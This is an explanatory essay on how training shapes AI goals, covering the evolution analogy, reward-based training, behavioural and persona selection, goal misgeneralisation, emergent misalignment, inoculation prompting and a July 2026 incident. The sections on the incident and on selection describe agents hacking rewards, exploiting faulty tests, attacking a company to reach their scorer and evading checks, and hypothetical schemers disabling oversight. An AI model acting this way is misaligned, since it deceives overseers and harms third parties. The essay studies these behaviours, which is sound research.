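1. Knowing that evolution or training produced a mind reveals little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. It would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.
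2. The AI systems that people start today will later be far more powerful than they were in training.
3. Nobody can therefore predict what those systems will want once they are able to kill us.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a trained system's goals *may* differ from its training objective, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that its goals are unpredictable. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critic summarises a stronger version of the argument, in which evolution is like a loss function, people do not want to minimise that loss, and so AI systems will not want to minimise theirs. Human evolution is a single example, so it can show that such a mismatch is possible but not that it is usual. The critic objects that evolution has no goals, but grants that the argument can be restated without assuming that it does.

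### Evolution shaped the learner

A more serious criticism is that the argument compares training with the wrong process. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes compares training to learning within a lifetime and the trained model to an adult's way of thinking. The code that engineers write corresponds to the human genome, so the engineers take the place of evolution. This comparison changes where to look for evidence about goals. But Byrnes, who was writing about how people would build artificial general intelligence, expected very difficult problems with its goals on either comparison.

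Quintin Pope applies a similar criticism to goals in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution changed genes, which built a brain with a way of learning and reward circuits, and each person's experience then shaped what they valued. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain changes twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Selection acts on the genes once in that time, and death then erases what the brain learned, except what culture passes on. By contrast, every step of gradient descent changes the network that people will use.

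Pope also denies that contraception shows what happens when a system leaves its training environment. People alive today learned their values in the modern world, so ancestral and modern people are like two networks with the same design but different training data. People who like ice cream have usually eaten it and found it rewarding, as one would expect if they had learned to like it.

Critics add that selection could not have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene and selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. Likewise, selection could not change w2 in the four-network population when every variant had a w2 of 0. A language model, however, is pretrained on text about honesty, its developers' intentions and reward, and later training could attach its goals to any of these. If the objection is right, a model is more likely to acquire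 the intended goal than the analogy with evolution suggests, but also more likely to acquire reward as a goal.

### Replies in defence of the evolution argument

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist called Doomimir grants that gradient descent differs from natural selection but thinks the differences do not affect the lesson. He points out that the concept of fitness appears nowhere in human motives. This is a fair reply if the lesson is only that a training criterion need not become a goal. It is not enough to show that goals will usually end up far from the criterion, because the differences between the two processes could affect how far.

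A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* generalises the red-door example and argues that selection always favours anything with the same effect as the intended criterion under the conditions at the time. The commenter also doubts that wanting to spread one's genes would have helped for most of human evolution. Working out how best to spread them takes effort and can lead to mistakes, so built-in appetites probably did better. Similarly, a model might do better in training with simple proxy goals than by working out from first principles what its trainers are measuring.

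Other defenders question whether human learning is a more encouraging comparison. In a reply to another of Pope's essays, *My objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a commenter argues that people can acquire many different values and have a strategy for learning which ones to adopt, drawing on their surroundings and their parents. If this strategy depends on inherited mechanisms, raising a network kindly might not have the same effect as raising a child kindly.

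The argument can also be made with a hypothetical designer in place of evolution. The designer wants people to have many descendants and gives them a learning brain, a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and some curiosity. These choices make sense on the savannah. The designer then leaves people alone for 100,000 years, and they invent diet drinks, video games and drugs that suppress hunger. The designer corresponds to the AI developers and a human lifetime to a training run, so the objection about levels no longer applies. But the example assumes that the designer never intervenes, whereas developers can retrain a model as long as they remain in control of it.

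In the limit of small mutations, mutation and selection follow the gradient on average. Some defenders of the evolution analogy infer that lessons about evolution should apply to gradient descent. But the proof assumes each genome has a fixed fitness score and leaves out any brain that learns during a lifetime, which is the part of human evolution in dispute. It therefore does not support an inference from human desires to those of a trained model.

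Critics have also challenged defenders to name anything the analogy predicts about neural networks apart from disaster, and defenders have offered several parallels. Networks can fit their training data too closely, much as species can become too specialised for one habitat. Networks that learn a second task often lose the ability to do the first, as species lose structures they no longer need. Networks trained to resist hostile inputs often perform somewhat worse overall, much as antibiotic-resistant bacteria tend to compete poorly with ordinary ones when there is no antibiotic.

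The critics replied that these parallels came after the fact, whereas the brain had inspired useful network designs in advance. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the company Mechanize's response to the 2025 book, similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The parallels do show that the analogy has some content, but none of them concerns goals, so they do little to support the prediction that people most often use the analogy to make.

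*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Breeders have a purpose and can reject animals with unwanted traits. This seems closer to what developers do, although a breeder can reject an animal only for traits that show up before it is sold.

### The argument from conditioning

The comparison with conditioning suggests that a model trained with rewards will have reward as its goal. Alex Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

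1. In policy-gradient training, reward is a number that determines how strongly an update reinforces what the model just did.
2. The update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
3. Those computations may concern the task and not the reward, so the model need not come to aim at reward.

For example, suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations as it does this are probably about the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens a tendency to deal with rubbish. The robot doesn't need to represent the reward button.

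The second step is only approximately true, because backpropagation strengthens whatever would have made the action more probable, whether or not it caused the action. But the approximation is often good. Suppose two pathways each multiply their input by two weights, both 1 in the active pathway and both 0.01 in a nearly inactive one. An update changes the active pathway's weights 100 times as much, because strong pathways learn faster, as in the race between pathways. A reward will therefore do little to strengthen a computation about reward that hardly affects the model's actions.

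Sam Ringer argues in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) that talk of "giving" a model reward wrongly suggests a biscuit that a dog can taste and want again. The training program only uses the reward to calculate an update to the model, so Ringer compares training to dog breeding instead. Critics replied that the biscuit is the better comparison, because the dog's brain does not get the biscuit either. Signals from the dog's mouth change its brain, so a single dog comes to behave differently without any breeding. The critics are right about the mechanism, since policy-gradient training also changes a single learner, but the model, unlike the dog, does not perceive its reward.

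### How reward could still become the goal

Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a goal, but it doesn't rule out the possibility. Adams and Dickinson's rats, for example, came to press a lever to get a particular food. A language model's training data includes text about reward models and automatic tests, so the model may already be able to reason about how its answer will be scored. If that reasoning raises the score, the update strengthens the reasoning too. Reward can then become a goal of the model, even on Turner's account.

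Training is more likely to produce a model that aims for a high score when doing the task properly doesn't always earn one. Suppose a model writes programs, and in 10 per cent of the tasks a program can pass the tests only by exploiting a mistake in them. A model that aims to write correct programs earns a reward in 90 per cent of tasks, while one that aims to pass the tests earns it in all of them. The aim of passing the tests also applies to unfamiliar tasks, where a proxy goal might no longer bring reward.

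A capable model might not come to aim at reward, however. Reasoning about the score takes time and can go wrong, and simpler habits may earn most of the available reward first. Little error would then remain to drive the learning of a later strategy. The outcome probably depends on how often the model reasons about the score early in training and how much extra reward this brings.

### Selection among motives

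Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" in December 2025 that covers both possibilities. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, explains the basic idea. A cognitive pattern is something inside a trained model that drives its behaviour. The actions a pattern causes can lead training to keep it, so that it still influences the model after release. Patterns whose actions do most to bring this about are more likely to be present at the end of training.

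The follow-up describes three kinds of pattern that do well by this standard.

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or influence after release, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** want something else in the long term, and seek reward in training so that they will have the power to get it later.
- **Kludges** want a collection of proxies that happened to bring reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that fits only the test cases.

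If only one way of behaving is best in training, all three behave that way, but they could differ greatly afterwards. A fitness-seeker might find new ways to get a high score, and a schemer might disable oversight. A kludge would be unlikely to carry out an ambitious plan unlike anything in its training.

A small calculation shows what selection can and cannot determine. Suppose that in the programming tasks, an honest helper, a kludge that exploits faulty tests and a reward-seeker start with 98, 1.5 and 0.5 per cent of the influence over a model's behaviour. The helper earns a reward in 90 per cent of tasks, and the other two earn one in every task. If influence follows the replicator equation in discrete rounds, the shares change as follows.

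| Motive | At the start | After 37 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest helper | 98% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| Kludge | 1.5% | 37.6% | 74.9% |
| Reward-seeker | 0.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Selection almost eliminates the helper, but the kludge stays exactly three times as common as the reward-seeker, because both earn the same rewards. Only their starting likelihoods, or a difference in how easily gradient descent can strengthen them, can determine which of the two training produces. Removing the faulty tests would leave all three at their original shares.

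The calculation depends on starting values that nobody knows. It also treats motives as separate units with shares, although they may overlap in the same weights. The model is therefore more useful for listing the goals that training could favour than for predicting which one it will produce. Its author regrets not stressing that it leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives. Reflection could turn out to be the dominant cause of those motives. Culture explains much of human motivation, and the author expects something similar once AI systems are stable enough to influence one another over long periods.

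The model applies to reward-based fine-tuning but barely to pretraining, where a pattern can affect its own survival only by predicting well, not by acting on the world.

### Selection among characters

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns during pretraining to simulate all sorts of people and fictional characters, because predicting text well requires predicting what they would write. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, then refines one of these characters, the Assistant that answers users. Marks and colleagues, who do not claim to have originated this idea, treat each training example as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

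Suppose a model starts with a 95 per cent probability that the Assistant is a careful helper and a 5 per cent probability that it is a saboteur. Training then includes an answer with insecure code that nobody requested. If a helper would write this 1 per cent of the time and a saboteur 50 per cent of the time, Bayes's rule raises the probability of a saboteur to about 72 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class, both characters might write it 90 per cent of the time, and the probability of a saboteur would stay at 5 per cent.

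The same answer can imply different things about the character who gave it, depending on the training prompt. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They recommend "inoculation prompting", which means rewording a training prompt so that the unwanted behaviour becomes an acceptable response.

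The behavioural selection model can explain inoculation prompting differently. If the prompts in the programming example gave permission to exploit faulty tests, an honest helper would also exploit them and earn the reward every time, so its share would stay at 98 per cent. The success of an inoculation prompt therefore cannot by itself show which account is right.

The persona account makes a more distinctive prediction, that the Assistant's likely traits should depend on the characters in the pretraining text. When researchers gave a Claude model the start of a sentence about its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal, which is familiar from stories about dangerous AI. They therefore favour adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training data.

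Proponents of the persona account are unsure how complete it is. The network might have aims of its own that belong to no character, and interpretability methods may find representations from pretraining more easily than ones that formed later. Long reward training might also build behaviour that no character in the pretraining text would have shown. If so, the persona account should become less accurate as reward training makes up a larger share of training.

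### Where the predictions differ

The views overlap more than the dispute over analogies suggests. In an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes maintains that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. But he accepts evolution as a perfectly good example of how training a model with some reward function need not give the model the goal of maximising that reward, or even knowledge of what the reward is.

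The evolution argument makes the least definite predictions, because its defenders mostly hold that goals are hard to foresee. Evidence could more clearly refute the other accounts. For example, suppose two models received the same rewards for the same acts in training, but one reasoned about the task and the other about its score. Turner's argument predicts that they would behave differently when doing the task well did not earn the highest score.

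| Question | Evolution argument | Reinforcement of computations | Behavioural selection | Persona selection | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can two models behave alike in training and differently afterwards? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All agree |
| Does the reason for a rewarded act matter? | No definite prediction | Yes, because the update strengthens the reasoning behind the act | Yes for later behaviour, but equally rewarded reasons are equally favoured | Yes, and changing the prompt can change the implied reason | The last three mostly agree |
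| Do goals track reward or its correlates? | Correlates, possibly strange ones | Usually correlates, but reward if the model was already reasoning about it | Either, with reward-seeking favoured where correlates fail in training | Neither directly, since goals follow from the character that the rewarded answers imply | All agree that reward need not become the goal, but not on what replaces it |
| Does the starting model matter? | No definite prediction | Yes, because training mainly strengthens computations that already occur | Yes, because starting likelihoods decide between equally rewarded motives | Yes, strongly, because pretraining supplies the characters | The last three agree, for different reasons |

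## What experiments and incidents show about learned goals

### An agent that learned to run right

The red-door maze has a close counterpart in a video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a small network to run and jump through computer-generated levels full of enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a goal other than the one its reward specified.

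As in the red-door mazes, the training rewards did not distinguish the two goals. But when coins were placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in the tests. If an agent that ignored the coins still bumped into half of the misplaced ones, it would miss the reward in only 1 per cent of levels, yet a difference of about that size was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure in a replication. It also reports a similar fix, in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

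Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in the training rewards had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, although half were useless. This is the best parallel to the evolutionary examples, because the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake when they had been useful only for opening chests.

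Another test bears on whether the CoinRun agent had come to want reward. PPO's reward-predicting network gave its highest predictions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where predicted reward was highest. This fits Turner's claim that reward need not become a goal, but it fits the evolution argument and behavioural selection equally well, since both allow for proxy goals. However, these networks started from random weights and had not been trained on any text about rewards, so they resemble our ancestors, who had no concept of a gene, more than they resemble a language model.

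### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Language models can also carry training over to situations that look unrelated. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

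They also made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour on the standard questions. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the reason for writing the code seemed to matter.

The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, without trials or rewards, so operant conditioning cannot explain the result. The persona account explains it fairly naturally, since insecure code that nobody requested suggests that its writer is a saboteur.

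Later studies make that explanation less certain. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking a model eight open-ended questions and having another model score the answers from 0 to 100. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence (*Position*, 2026). Of the coherent answers, 5.88 per cent were misaligned after training on odd aesthetic preferences and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological ones. *Position* cites a rate of 4.01 per cent from another study that used deliberately insecure code. Since odd tastes are hardly evidence of malice, perhaps training on any answers unlike a normal assistant's moves a model away from its usual character, which is a weaker claim than the one about saboteurs.

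The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports the effect in only 6 of 23 tests after correcting for the number of tests, with larger models more affected. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds no clear relationship with model size across eight openly available models and thirteen datasets. It also reports that the measured rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Emergent misalignment is real, but a single percentage for one model is weak evidence of how strong its new tendencies are.

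### The same answers with a different explanation

A stricter version of the teaching control keeps the trained answers exactly the same and changes only the instructions before them. Two groups published this test of inoculation prompting in October 2025. They asked for the bad behaviour during training, then removed the request when testing the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included no special prompt, the model went on to answer other questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training example began with the instruction that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

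They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, exploitation of flawed tests, and unpopular tastes such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Broad misbehaviour almost disappeared with all three, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. For the insecure code, a prompt that described the hidden errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention them had no such effect.

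Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, used smaller models and four other kinds of flawed data.

| Model | Flaw in the training data | Instruction added in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B base | Programs written only to pass the visible test | Write code that passes this test and fails on other inputs |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews that mention ambience always have high ratings | Rate reviews that mention ambience more highly |
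| Gemma 2B | The user's proposed solution is always right, and the model praises it | Behave as if the user is correct |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Write a mean reply |

In each setting, some of these instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in later tests without much loss of the useful skill. With two of the four prompts tried on the programming data, the first model wrote more correct programs than before, although every program it had trained on was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one about a different programming language, worked much worse.

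This is a good test because the answers, the loss function and the training method are the same with and without the instruction. If training only made an act more common, the models should have learned the same thing in both cases. Instead, what they learned depended on what the prompt already explained. The evolution argument gives no reason to expect this result, but the other accounts of goals are all compatible with it.

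### Why asking for bad behaviour reduces it

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answer less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This closely resembles blocking in Kamin's rats, which learned almost nothing about the light because they already expected the shock. Rescorla and Wagner's rule can show the similarity. Here the prompt is one signal, the rest of the conversation (the background) is another, and a strength of 1 fully predicts the bad behaviour.

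| Prompt during training | Strength of the prompt, before and after | Strength of the background, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | Absent | 0, then 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0, then 0.5 | 0, then 0.5 |
| Asks for the behaviour | 0.9, then 0.95 | 0, then 0.05 |

When the researchers remove the prompt, only the background remains, so the model they asked to misbehave now misbehaves least. The calculation also predicts that prompts which bring out more bad behaviour before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between how much bad behaviour a prompt brought out and how well it protected. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, although a matching prompt about a character who writes in capitals was less effective.

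The explanation is incomplete, because some prompts work even though they don't produce the behaviour before training. None of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried on the Qwen 2 base model made it cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports prompts that often failed to produce the unwanted trait in the original model. A relevant prompt may be easier to learn from. In the calculation, a prompt whose effect started at 0 but grew nine times as fast as the background's would end at 0.9 and leave the background at 0.1. Small changes in wording can also make a large difference. Telling Gemma to "respond" as if the user's solution was correct worked much less well than telling it to "behave" that way.

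The Spanish example can be explained without any judgement about character, which counts in favour of the simpler explanation. But the persona account better explains the recorder solos, where a prompt about malice prevented misbehaviour that the data did not contain. Tan and colleagues think the model may perceive malicious intent in such data anyway. Both explanations could be partly right, since a character can help make an answer unsurprising.

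### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

If the model has mostly learned to behave badly in response to the prompt, the bad behaviour should return when the prompt does. Dubiński and colleagues found that it does. They found the same weakness in two other common remedies, mixing good training data with the bad and training the model on good data afterwards. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to ordinary questions and to questions containing a cue from training.

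| Training | Model | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them for fish and poisonous | GPT-4o | A question about boredom on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Ordinary chat mixed with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | A request to format the answer as Python text | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | The same request | Near zero | 0.41% |
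| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' original control, because the teaching context had confined the misbehaviour without wholly preventing it. (GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent with a similar cue.)

Rescorla and Wagner's rule also explains why mixing in good data hides the problem. In the recipe data, poison appears in every recipe with fish and in no others. The background signals also appear in all the harmless recipes, so their strength falls back towards 0 and fish ends up with all the strength. The rule does not explain why the model gives malicious answers about fishing trips when the training data contained only recipes.

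It also doesn't explain why triggers can differ so much from the training prompt. Models inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" sometimes misbehaved when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that a negated training cue often still brings out the behaviour. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the strongest triggers produce internal activity most like the training prompt's, and this similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts does.

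These findings are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model one new character with one set of goals. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. A developer who tests the model on ordinary questions could then easily miss such a persona.

### Models that learned to exploit their rewards

All these language-model experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what happens when models learn from rewards. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in November 2025, using reinforcement learning from Anthropic's production training. Their models learned to exploit flawed rewards on programming tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later training with human feedback left misbehaviour that depended on context. Telling the models during training that they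 were allowed to exploit the rewards substantially reduced the broader misbehaviour.

A successful exploit earns a reward whether or not the prompt permits exploits. If rewarding exploits simply taught models to want reward, permission should have made little difference. The persona account and behavioural selection can both explain why permission helps, so the result does not favour one over the other.

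Dubiński and colleagues tested whether learning from a model's own answers prevents the problem from returning. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When later tests included that prompt, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. A model's own answers are already fairly probable, so there is less error to learn from. This is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training on such answers changes few weights. The approach did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.

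*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes another way an exploit might spread. A model that finds one weakness in its scoring may learn a general strategy of pursuing whatever the evaluator can be made to reward. Such a model would be seeking high scores, whereas the models in the insecure-code experiments gave answers that had nothing to do with scores. The two kinds of misbehaviour could have different causes, even if both begin with bad programs.

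### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents took part, and their main motive seemed to be to find out how their test was scored. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete properly.

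METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. About 60 seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding or reaching the scorer. The agents also worked hard to get around an apparently nonexistent check on how they had solved their tasks. They were therefore acting on beliefs about the scoring, not just repeating moves that had once been rewarded.

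This looks like the reward-seeking that behavioural selection allows for, but it could equally be a trained habit. If training had often rewarded agents for working out how a task would be graded, an agent might investigate the grader whenever it got stuck, without caring about the score for its own sake. A reward-seeking agent would show the same interest in the grader and write much the same reasoning. Some agents also took risks with their own tasks to get information for others, which a simple wish for a high score does not explain.

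Adams and Dickinson could distinguish a goal from a habit only because they made the food worthless to some rats. A single incident has no such comparison group. A comparable experiment would put many copies of an agent in the same situation and convince some of them that nobody would use their scores. Agents that wanted a high score should then lose interest in the scorer, while agents acting from habit should carry on as before.

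The evidence about motives is also weaker than it looks from the numbers. AI agents did most of the classification. METR says these agents are often unreliable, and it did not have time to check their results in detail. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so its findings cannot show whether rewards were responsible.

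### Other explanations

Some of what looks like a goal acquired in fine-tuning may come from pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI systems. Extra documents about AI misbehaving made the models misbehave noticeably more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. These results favour the accounts in which the starting model matters. They also show that a model can acquire a harmful tendency by learning to predict text, without the tendency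 being selected for its consequences.

A model may also be imitating a character without having any lasting goal of its own. In one experiment that Dubiński and colleagues revisited, the training data included 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers, all in an unusual format, that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. When later asked to answer in that format, the model gave its name as Hitler about 31 per cent of the time and became broadly misaligned. Nobody had rewarded it for pursuing Hitler's aims. It had apparently linked those facts to Hitler and filled in the rest from other text it was trained on.

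It is hard to infer a goal from behaviour even in CoinRun, where few goals are possible. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right reached 59.13 per cent of randomly placed coins. A baseline agent reached 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent's score is little evidence that its goal was the coin. Its small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

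Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell whether an agent is pursuing any goal. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing one of a list of goals with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule. In a small grid where every square was a possible goal, the method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7 per cent for an agent that had merely memorised a route and got stuck. But the method needs a list of possible goals, which nobody has for a language model, and a starting probability for each. Langosco and colleagues say these are generally hard to provide.
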